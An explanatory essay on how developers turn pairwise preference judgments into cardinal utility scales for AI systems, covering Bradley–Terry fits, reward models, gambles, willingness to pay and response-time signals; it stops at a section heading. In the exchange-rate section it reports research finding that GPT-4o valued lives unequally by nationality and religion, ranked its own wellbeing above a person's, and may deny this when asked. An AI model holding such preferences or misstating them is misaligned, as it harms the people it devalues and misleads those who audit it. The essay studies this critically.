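# Turning Preferences over Options into Cardinal Utilities for AI Systems

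## What a utility scale is and which decisions need one

A utility scale assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. Psychologists and economists have built such scales for about a century to describe how people choose. AI developers build them from judgments of the form "this answer is better than that one" and use the numbers to train models, select training data, choose between plans, or describe what a model prefers.

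Suppose a software agent has to repair a failing web service and can restart the server (A), roll back the last update (B) or rewrite the faulty module (C). Its developers show the plans in pairs to a hundred engineers, of whom 73 prefer B to A, 88 prefer C to B and 95 prefer C to A. The agent cannot tell from these percentages what to do if the rewrite might fail, so the developers convert them into one number per plan: 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. How the agent can safely use these numbers depends on which of their features come from the engineers' preferences and which the developers chose arbitrarily.

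The three plans are the *options*. An option can be anything a judge can compare with something else, such as a plan, a model's answer to a question, or an outcome described in text. The *judge* makes the comparison, and can be one person, a group like the engineers, or a language model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used language models as judges in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed a model two at a time. They asked which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B".

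### Order and differences

*Ordinal utilities* are numbers that carry information only through their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the preferences are complete (the judge can rank any two options, ties allowed) and transitive (if C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A). Any other numbers that keep the same order represent the preferences equally well, so if the developers know only how the plans rank, they can score them either 0, 1 and 3 or 0, 1 and 100.

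A *cardinal utility* is a number whose differences can be compared in size. Only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Two sets of numbers $u$ and $u'$ are the same cardinal scale if

$$u' = a \cdot u + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

which mathematicians call a positive affine transformation. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one. So is the step from (0, 1, 3) to (10, 12, 16), with $a = 2$ and $b = 10$. No choice of $a$ and $b$ leads from (0, 1, 3) to (0, 1, 100), which shares only the order.

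The difference shows as soon as there is risk. Say the rewrite has a 20% chance of working, and a failed rewrite leaves the service where a restart would have left it. The agent compares the sure result of rolling back with the average of C and A, weighted by their chances:

| Scores for A, B, C | Step from B to C, relative to step from A to B | Expected utility of trying the rewrite | Utility of rolling back | Choice |
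|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | Roll back |
| 10, 12, 16 | 2 | 11.2 | 12 | Roll back |
| 0, 1, 100 | 99 | 20 | 1 | Try the rewrite |

On the first two scales, the rewrite is worth trying if its chance of success exceeds one third, but on the last, a chance just above one in a hundred is enough. The first two agree because they differ only in their zero and unit. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number $a$ and adding $b$ does the same to every average of them, so the gamble with the higher average utility still has the higher average. A cardinal scale therefore adds to the order the ratios between intervals, which stay the same under any change of zero and unit.

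The same arithmetic can be run backwards to measure utility. Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theory on it in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with three holiday destinations. Somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If lotteries are worth their expected utility, Bangkok's utility must be three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could then have utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this assumption holds for anyone whose preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms. Such a person chooses as though maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that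 function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

### Scores behind noisy judgments

The engineers never compared lotteries, but their disagreements are also evidence of how far apart the options are. A *random utility model* uses this evidence. It assumes that each option has a score, that each judgment adds random noise to the score, and that the judge picks the option with the higher total. The closer two scores are, the more often the noise reverses their order. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (Thurstone, 1927) considers an observer comparing specimens of handwriting for excellence, and uses the term "discriminal process" for whatever happens in the observer in response to each specimen. Thurstone left open whether this process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because the measurement did not depend on it.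 In what is now called a Thurstone model, the noise follows a normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues fitted one to their language models' answers, with a separate mean and variance for each outcome.

The *Bradley–Terry model* replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. If options $i$ and $j$ have scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that the judge prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

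Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%, which is how the repair plans got the scores 0, 1 and 3. With messier data, developers usually choose the scores that make the observed judgments most probable. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted percentages unchanged, but doubling every score changes them, because the formula as written ties the unit to the noise. One unit is the gap at which the higher-scoring option wins 73% of the time, so someone who prefers the scale 10, 12, 16 has to halve the differences before putting them into the formula. Ernst Zermelo rated chess players by much the same method in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model named after them in 1952. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the same ratio form from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition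 that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available.

Noise in the engineers' judgments helps reveal the distances between the plans. If all hundred engineers had preferred B to A, C to B and C to A, the developers would have learned the order of the plans but nothing about the distances. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this for sequences of actions, showing that comparisons with logistic noise narrow down the underlying reward more than comparisons without any error. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The distances therefore come partly from the judgments and partly from an assumption about how judges err. If the noise is assumed to be normal instead of logistic, the engineers' 73% and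 88% make the step from B to C about 1.9 times the step from A to B instead of 2. The two models differ more when the percentages are more lopsided.

A *reward model* extends the scale to options that nobody has compared, such as a fourth plan when only three have scores. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chosen response a high probability of winning. The score serves as the reward when they train another model. Because each pair shares a prompt, the data cannot determine the *prompt offset*, a constant added to the scores of all responses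 to one prompt.

Whether such a score counts as a utility is disputed. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert argues that the field relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify fitting one number, while human preferences meet essentially none of the theorem's conditions: they change during and after labelling, depend on framing, can be circular and have many dimensions. This objection is strong against an agent that uses a reward model's scores to decide which gambles to take, but weaker against a developer who only wants the best of eight drafts, because that developer never uses the sizes of the differences between scores.

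### What each use demands

Skalse and colleagues give a test for how much information a scale must contain for a given use. The test compares all the scales that fit the data equally well. If they all lead to the same decision, the ambiguity is harmless for that use. Otherwise the data are insufficient, and gathering more judgments of the same kind won't fix that. The table applies this test to five common uses, and its last column lists the changes to the numbers that leave the decision the same.

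| Use | What the scores must supply | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of *n* answers to one prompt | Order | Any change that keeps the order, even a different one for each prompt |
| Choosing under risk | Differences that can be compared in size | $a \cdot u + b$ with $a > 0$ |
| Filtering answers to many prompts with one cut-off | A common zero across prompts | One order-preserving change for all prompts, applied to the cut-off as well |
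| Adding up several people's utilities | A common unit | $a \cdot u_i + b_i$, with the same $a > 0$ for everybody |
| Acting only if a plan beats doing nothing | A meaningful zero | Any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |

Picking the best answer places the fewest requirements on a utility scale. Among the repair plans, C has the highest utility on all three scales. A prompt offset cannot change which answer is best, because it raises every candidate's utility equally.

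An agent that acts in an uncertain environment chooses among lotteries at every step, even when nobody offers it an explicit gamble. Skalse and colleagues found that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of preference data contain enough information to compute an optimal policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). Error-free comparisons do not, because they reveal only the order of the options, which is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Some training methods also depend on the unit of the scale. Developers often add a second term to the objective, such as a bonus for keeping the agent's actions varied. Doubling all the rewards then halves the relative weight of the bonus, which generally changes what the agent learns.

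Prompt offsets can distort the results when a developer filters responses by score. Suppose the developer keeps every response that scores above 2. Three responses to one prompt score 0, 1 and 3, and three responses to another score 5, 6 and 8. The filter keeps one response to the first prompt and all three to the second. The second set may be better, or the network may give higher scores to any response to the second prompt. Comparisons within each prompt can't show which explanation is right, because the two sets of scores differ only by a constant of 5. If the cut-off is not at the common zero, the prompts need a common unit as well, because doubling one prompt's scores can raise a response from 1.5 to 3 without moving the zero.

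Adding different people's utilities requires a common unit. Say the operations team gains 2 on its own scale if the agent picks C over B, and the sales team loses 3 on its scale. The sum favours B. But the operations team's scale is equally valid with all its numbers doubled, and then the gain is 4 and the sum favours C. Measuring each person more carefully does not provide a common unit, because two people can agree on every choice, lotteries included, while one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other thinks it the best of a bad lot (another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory). The unit has to come from another source. The scales do not need a common zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, because each person's constant $b_i$ is added to the total for every plan and cancels when the plans are compared,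 at least when the total covers the same people under each plan.

To apply the table's rule "Act only if the plan beats doing nothing", an agent must know how doing nothing scores, because a cardinal scale has no fixed zero. If the engineers' judgments are scored 0, 1 and 3, an agent that acts on any score above zero would refuse to restart the server. If the same judgments are scored 10, 12 and 16, it would agree to. The engineers can fix this by including "do nothing" among the options they compare. Its score is then the threshold, and the rule requires only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues show the same thing in their setting. Noisy comparisons between complete courses of action from a starting point leave a constant in the total reward undetermined. The constant is determined if the judge can also compare fragments, including the empty fragment, in which nothing happens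 and the reward is zero.

A scale can also have a meaningful zero without having meaningful differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice gives the example of a head-count rule, which prefers the policy that leaves fewer people below a welfare level of zero, as a simple poverty statistic would. Each person's scale can be stretched or squeezed differently without changing the count, as long as zero stays fixed. A developer who wants an AI system to avoid plans that leave anyone worse off than inaction would need only a reliable judgment, for each person, of whether a plan is worse for them than doing nothing.

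## Deciding what the size of a utility difference means

The repair plans' scores of 0, 1 and 3 came from how often the engineers disagreed. The developers could instead have asked the engineers which gambles they would accept, how much they would pay for a better plan, or how strongly they preferred it. These questions can produce different sizes for the utility difference between the same two plans, and an agent weighing a 20% chance of success will base its choice on whichever sizes it is given.

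Many economists have held that choices cannot reveal the size of a preference. On this view, called ordinalism, somebody who picks coffee over tea shows that they prefer coffee but not by how much. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace ordinalism to the early twentieth century, when economists found that they could derive the theory of consumer demand from rankings alone. The philosopher Patrick Suppes disagreed, and from the 1950s on he studied gambles, repeated choices and exchanges, looking for kinds of choice that show whether a person prefers $w$ to $x$ more than they prefer $y$ to $z$.

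### Choice frequency

Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of judgments in which the judge picks $a$ over $b$. The economist Gerard Debreu worked out when such shares behave like distances. The main condition, which goes back to Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), concerns any four options:

$$p(a,b) \ge p(c,d) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad p(a,c) \ge p(b,d).$$

Suppose the engineers also consider a fourth plan, moving the service to a spare server (D). Of the engineers, 73% prefer B to A, and 60% prefer D to C. If a higher percentage means a larger utility difference, the difference between A and B is larger than the difference between C and D. The total difference between A and D is the same whether we go through B or C, so the difference between B and D must be smaller than the difference between A and C. Since 95% of the engineers prefer C to A, no more than 95% can prefer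 D to B. If 97% do, no set of utilities fits the answers, whatever curve the developers use to turn differences into percentages.

Debreu also required a rich supply of options. For example, if the judge picks $a$ over $b$ 60% of the time and $a$ over $c$ 80% of the time, there must be an option over which the judge picks $a$ exactly 70% of the time. These conditions, together with the rule that $p(a,b)$ and $p(b,a)$ add up to 1, guarantee a utility function with $p(a,b) \ge p(c,d)$ exactly when $u(a) - u(b) \ge u(c) - u(d)$, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. The theorem doesn't assume a logistic curve or any other particular curve. Three or four repair plans are far too few to meet the richness requirement, though, so in practice we rely on the curve in the Bradley–Terry model to determine the sizes of the utility differences.

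A scale can pass Debreu's test without measuring how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Someone offered $1.01 or $1.00 a thousand times might take the larger sum 999 times, which gives a Bradley–Terry gap of $\ln(0.999/0.001) \approx 6.9$. The same person, torn between two careers, might favor one of them 60% of the time, which gives a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. On this scale, the one-cent difference is about 17 times as large as the difference between the careers. This happens because choice frequencies reflect how certain the person is that $1.01 is better, even though their preference for it is weak.

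The error comes from an assumption about noise. Whatever makes a dollar look attractive on a given day makes $1.01 look attractive too, so the noise in the two scores nearly cancels when the judge compares them. Thurstone's 1927 equation allowed for this with a correlation $\rho$ between the two noise terms:

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}}\right),$$

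where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, and the $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the means and variances of the two scores. With equal variances and $\rho$ close to 1, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny difference in utility produces an almost certain choice. Mazeika and colleagues treat the noise as independent, which sets $\rho$ to zero. A fit of that kind can only explain near-certain choices with a large difference in utility relative to the noise.

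In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise the same problem for training data. Almost every judge will prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The two choice frequencies are nearly the same, so the Bradley–Terry gaps are too. Whitfill and Slocum add that most real datasets contain only one judgment per pair of responses, so developers can't observe the frequency. A reward model has to infer it from similar pairs.

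Choice frequencies remain the natural source for predicting choices. They may also track strength of preference if all the comparisons are about equally hard. Baccelli and Mongin point out that Suppes clearly took gambles as evidence of how strong a preference is, but it is unclear whether he thought the same of choice frequencies.

### Gambles

The choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam was a *standard gamble*. To use one on the repair plans, the developers vary the rewrite's chance of success until an engineer is indifferent between trying it and rolling back the update. If that happens at 70%, and they set the utility of a restart (A) or a failed rewrite to 0 and of a working rewrite (C) to 1, then rolling back (B) gets

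$$u(B) = 0.7 \cdot 1 + 0.3 \cdot 0 = 0.7.$$

The percentages had put B one third of the way from A to C. If the rewrite has a 50% chance of success, an agent would try it based on the utilities from the percentages but roll back based on the utility from the gamble. The agent should roll back, at least if it is acting for this engineer, who has answered the exact question it faces.

Gambles can also compare two differences with each other. Offer a coin toss between $w$ and $z$, or a coin toss between $x$ and $y$. Somebody who follows expected utility prefers the first toss if

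$$\tfrac12 u(w) + \tfrac12 u(z) > \tfrac12 u(x) + \tfrac12 u(y),$$

which rearranges to $u(w) - u(x) > u(y) - u(z)$. Baccelli and Mongin report that Suppes and his colleague Donald Davidson used only gambles of this sort and left out sure options, because they worried that people like or dislike gambling for its own sake. The standard gamble has that weakness. An engineer who hates uncertainty may demand a 70% chance of success even if rolling back is only slightly better than restarting. A developer who wants the agent to be as cautious as the engineer may be happy with the result, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how much better the rollback is.

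The judge also has to weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities. In 1957 Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel looked for an event that people treat as an even chance. Their subjects seemed to prefer heads to tails, or odd numbers on a die to even ones, so the experimenters engraved a die with two meaningless syllables, ZEJ and ZOJ. They used it to measure utilities for sums of a few cents, but the data didn't settle whether people follow expected utility. Similarly, a language model that reads "70% chance" in a prompt may not weigh it as 0.7, and the distortion will then end up in the fitted utilities.

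Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models value a lottery at the expected utility of its outcomes, using utilities fitted to the models' choice frequencies. They added lotteries to the set of outcomes the models compared, so each lottery $L$ got its own fitted utility $U(L)$. In explicit lotteries, the text states the chances, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". In implicit ones, the model has to estimate them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by that candidate's chance of being the winner if a Democrat wins. The researchers then measured how far $U(L)$ was from the expected utility.

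The average error shrank as the models became more capable. For implicit lotteries, its correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about −0.68. The error depends on the size of the utility differences as well as the order of the options. If $0, the lottery and $100 have utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, cubing the utilities preserves the order but moves the lottery to 0.125, while the average of the two prizes stays at 0.5. However, lotteries whose prizes have nearly the same utility are an easy test, because the error will be small on any scale if the model places the lottery between the prizes. Developers also can't infer the size of their own agent's error from a trend across models (all from 2024 or earlier), so they would have to repeat the test with the gambles that the agent will face.

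Passing the test still wouldn't show that the utilities measure satisfaction. Baccelli and Mongin call von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities "relatively cardinal" because their differences have definite sizes only as long as one evaluates gambles by averaging utilities. Taking the exponential of every gamble's average utility would change the sizes of the differences but leave all choices between gambles the same. The utilities can therefore be used to compute averages, but treating them as amounts of satisfaction requires a further argument.

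### Exchange

Suppes and Muriel Winet proposed in 1955 to compare utility differences by looking at which trade a person chooses. In their example, a housewife has a toaster and a waxer and can swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she makes the first swap, her preference for the waffle iron over the toaster is stronger than her preference for the blender over the waxer. Baccelli and Mongin note that when both swaps are for the worse, nobody would make either voluntarily, so an experimenter has to force a choice.

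Other exchange methods vary the quantity of a good until the judge is indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues did this with outcomes of the form "$N$ units of $X$", where $X$ could be the lives of people from a certain country or the wellbeing of a certain individual. They took the fitted utility of each quantity and drew a curve through the results for each good:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Two quantities of different goods are worth the same where their curves have the same height. If both goods have the same $a$,

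$$a \ln N_1 + b_1 = a \ln N_2 + b_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{N_2}{N_1} = e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a},$$

so one unit of good 1 is worth $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$ units of good 2. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one life from Japan as much as roughly ten from the United States, and one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christians' lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

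These rates are sensitive to small errors because they depend exponentially on $b$: an error of $\varepsilon$ in $b_1$ multiplies the rate by $e^{\varepsilon/a}$. If $a$ is 0.2, for example, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a difference of only 0.46 between $b_1$ and $b_2$, while the paper's utilities range from about −3 to 3. An error of 0.1 turns a rate of 10 into 16, and an error of 0.3 turns it into 45. Mazeika and colleagues discarded goods whose curve fitted badly (a mean squared error above 0.05), but this doesn't remove every error. If the phrase describing one group lowers the utility of every quantity by the same amount, $b$ is wrong but the curve fits just as well.

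If the goods have different values of $a$, there isn't a single rate at all. The quantity of good 2 that matches $N_1$ units of good 1 is then

$$N_2 = N_1^{\,a_1/a_2} \, e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a_2}.$$

If $a_1/a_2 = 0.8$ and one life of the first kind is worth ten of the second, then a thousand lives of the first kind would be worth about 2,500 of the second, a rate of two and a half to one.

Developers can check such a rate without relying on the curve. They can ask the model to choose between one life and ten many times and see whether it picks each about half the time. Indifference doesn't depend on the size of any utility difference, because every change of scale that keeps the order of the utilities also keeps ties.

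To get from ties to the size of a difference, we also have to choose a good as the yardstick and assume that every unit of it is equally valuable. The logarithmic curve conflicts with this assumption, because going from one life to two adds $a \ln 2$ to the utility, as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Taken at face value, this means the second thousand lives matter no more than the second life. A more charitable reading is that the model picks 2 over 1 about as reliably as 2,000 over 1,000, in which case treating the curve as a measure of value again confuses certainty with strength.

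### Money

Money is the most common measure. Whitfill and Slocum proposed using it to train language models because they think ordinary preference data lack the information needed to choose between two models. Suppose Ana and Ben are each developing a product and must choose between the same two models. Model 1 answers a medical question better, model 2 writes a better poem, and all their other answers are the same. Ana prefers model 1 because accurate medical answers matter most to her, while Ben prefers model 2 because his users mainly want poems. Yet both would label model 1's medical answer and model 2's poem as better, so their data would be identical. A training algorithm that uses only these labels must select the same model for both, so one of them gets the model they like less. Collecting more labels doesn't help, since Ana's and Ben's would still be the same.

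Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from ordinal comparisons. They illustrate this with three prompts. On one prompt, the first model fixes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100. The second model is better on the other two prompts by 0.2 each. The second model therefore wins two of the three comparisons, even though the first model's advantage in utility is 100 and the second's totals only 0.4.

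The proof assumes that a label shows only which response is better. It doesn't cover noisy labels whose frequency depends on the size of the difference, which is how the Bradley–Terry model gets its sizes. Against that model, Whitfill and Slocum rely on the separate argument about spelling errors and medical advice. They also prove that two reward functions rank all models in the same way exactly when

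$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a \, r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0,$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The prompt offset $b(x)$ is harmless because every model has to answer every prompt, so the same constants enter every model's total. The unit $a$ has to be the same for all prompts, and that is what money is supposed to provide.

For Whitfill and Slocum's dataset, five people compared pairs of responses to over 25,000 prompts. The conversations came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. The labelers stated the most they would be happy to pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. No money changed hands, but the researchers cite studies finding no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Some labelers gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. The labelers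 reported that giving values took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?". In one with a low value (0.13), both responses explained the term "nuclear family" and the better one was more formal.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained a reward function so that the difference between two responses matches the stated amount $w_i$:

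$$\min_r \sum_i \big( r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i \big)^2.$$

In their experiments, they applied the same idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Their version, CDPO, uses amounts instead of choices.

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in which labelers compared two models that differed on only three prompts. The labelers judged each prompt separately and then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, the labeler liked the model CDPO favoured at least as much as the alternative 90% of the time, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The amounts predicted a judgment that the same people made separately, which a common unit should make possible.

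In the next experiment, an existing reward model replaced the human, and its scores were treated as correct. CDPO, trained on the exact differences in score, reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, which was trained on only the sign of each difference. This shows how much a training method can gain from the sizes when they are known without error, but not that people can supply them.

The last experiment used the human amounts to train a model with 7 billion parameters:

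| Measure | DPO (choices) | CDPO (amounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labeler's preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

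CDPO did about as well as DPO overall. It was more accurate on the pairs that people or Claude considered important and less accurate on style, as one would expect if the amounts carry information about importance. But the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report standard errors only for the three-prompt experiment.

They also argue that the amounts contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This argument is weak because the logistic curve describes the noise in repeated judgments of one pair, and the model does not specify how the differences vary from pair to pair. A better argument is that CDPO predicted new willingness-to-pay values with an error 56% smaller than DPO's, although CDPO had the advantage of training on such values.

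A more basic objection is that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. A student might pay $2 for a correction for which a surgeon would pay $20, even if both care about it equally. Adding up dollars then gives the surgeon ten times the student's influence. Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility is *quasi-linear* in money, meaning that each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility however much the person already has. This is reasonable for one person and small sums. To make different people comparable, they divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, so the surgeon's larger budget no longer counts. But this treats everyone's preferences as equally strong on average, which can remove real differences. If one labeler gets the medical prompts and another the poems, a typical medical correction will look no more important than a typical change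 to a poem. Developers who let a language model set the amounts avoid the problem of labelers' incomes, but they have to audit the model's dollar judgments instead.

### Stated strength, response time and agreement

It takes less work to ask judges whether their preference is slight or clear, or to time their answers, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. But these signals have no natural unit. One person may call a preference "clear" that another would call "slight", and a slow reader takes longer over every pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the signals, and only among comparisons where that order is likely to reflect strength of preference, such as those made by the same person.

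Their method sorts each such group of comparisons from the strongest signal to the weakest. At the bottom it adds an artificial entry with a fixed strength of zero. The reward model predicts a difference $s_i$ between the chosen and the rejected response in each comparison, and training makes the observed ranking as probable as possible under a rule that fills the places one after another:

$$P(\text{comparison } j \text{ comes next}) = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{remaining}} e^{s_k}}.$$

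If a judge decides two comparisons in 1.2 and 2.3 seconds, and the reward model predicts differences of 1.7 and 0.5 for them, the faster one ranks first with probability $e^{1.7}/(e^{1.7} + e^{0.5} + e^{0}) \approx 0.67$. The slower one ranks above the zero entry with probability $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5} + e^{0}) \approx 0.62$, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 0.42. Swapping the two predictions would lower it to 0.17. Training therefore pushes the model towards larger differences for faster decisions. The zero entry also pushes the differences to be positive, so that the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. With a single comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

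In simulations with known utilities, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The simulated judges' response times depended on the utility differences, and shuffling the times made the results worse. To check the sizes separately from the order, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the correlation between the true and predicted absolute differences, and this also improved. Real datasets don't contain true utilities, so nobody can compute this correlation exactly for them.

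Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of human judgments about language models' responses, and scored them on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The choice of signal made a large difference. Response times performed poorly, possibly because the 227 crowdworkers also had to rate categories and write justifications, which obscured how long the choice itself took. Stated strength, "slight" or "clear", improved the score by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.41$). Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved the score by 3 points, and matched the ordinary fit with about 30% fewer pairs.

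This success supports using agreement to train a more accurate reward model from limited data, but it doesn't show that the model's reward differences measure how much people care. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model puts the better response first, not whether it gets the size of the difference right. Agreement among four judges is a choice frequency, and all four will agree about a spelling error even if it matters little to them. Response times may well have the same problem even under ideal conditions, since a person will choose $1.01 over $1.00 very quickly.

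### Choosing a source

Developers should ask the judges about the same kind of trade-off that the system will later make.

| What the system will do | Where to get the sizes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which option judges will pick | Choice frequencies | Debreu's condition on sets of four options |
| Choose between plans with uncertain results | Gambles over the results of such plans | Whether the utilities predict choices between new gambles |
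| Trade an improvement on one prompt against a loss on another | Willingness to pay | Whether the amounts predict which whole model the judge prefers |
| Trade quantities of one good for another | Exchange rates | Whether the judge is indifferent at the predicted rate |
| Learn an order from few comparisons | Agreement, stated strength or response time | Whether a shuffled signal works just as well |

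These sources can disagree even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) used a single mathematical result to study cardinal utility for gambles, random choices and options made up of independent parts, but the shared mathematics doesn't make the resulting scales the same. The rollback was a third of the way from the restart to the rewrite by the engineers' percentages and 70% of the way by one engineer's gamble, and it might be somewhere else by the prices they would pay.

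Developers who have utilities from both gambles and payments can plot one set against the other. If the points lie on a rising straight line, the scales differ only in their zero and unit, and developers can use either. If the points lie on a rising curve, the options are in the same order in both sets, but the relative sizes of the differences between them don't match. Averaging the two sets would then produce sizes that match neither the judges' gambles nor their payments. For an agent that has to decide whether to risk the rewrite, developers should keep the utilities from the gambles.

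## Collecting comparisons and fitting utilities to a fixed list of options

To estimate utilities from choice frequencies, developers need a list of options, a record of judgments about pairs of them, and a model that turns those judgments into one score per option. Decisions at each step, even ones that look minor, such as how to count a refusal, change how far apart the scores are.

### Comparing or scoring

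Developers could ask for a rating of each option, say from 0 to 100, instead of asking which of two is better. Ratings seem to contain more information, because two ratings also show which option won. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this with human judges. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker was randomly assigned either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, they counted how often workers disagreed.

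| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
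| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Direct comparisons contained fewer errors in every task, so people apparently don't compare two things by first putting a number on each. Comparing was also faster, partly because a pair takes one comparison instead of two ratings.

A comparison still reveals only which item won, so the lower error rate doesn't settle which method gives better scores. Shah and colleagues worked out the expected squared error per item for $n$ judgments about $d$ items. With ratings it is $d\sigma_c^2/n$, where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. With comparisons that follow a Thurstone model with noise $\sigma_o$, it lies between

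$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the items get further apart relative to the noise. Since $d$ and $n$ enter both errors in the same way, the better method depends on how noisy each is and not on how much data the developers can afford. The theorem doesn't tell them where the threshold lies, though, because its two bounds differ by a factor of at least 400,000.

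Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers. In their own trials, which used the answers of five workers at a time, comparisons gave more accurate values for the distances (a squared error of 0.17 against 0.33) and the piano notes (0.44 against 0.51), and about equally accurate values for the spelling mistakes (0.36 against 0.35). Preferences have no known answers, so developers testing the methods on preferences, or on a language model, would instead have to check which method better predicts the judge's later choices.

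### Wording the question and counting the answers

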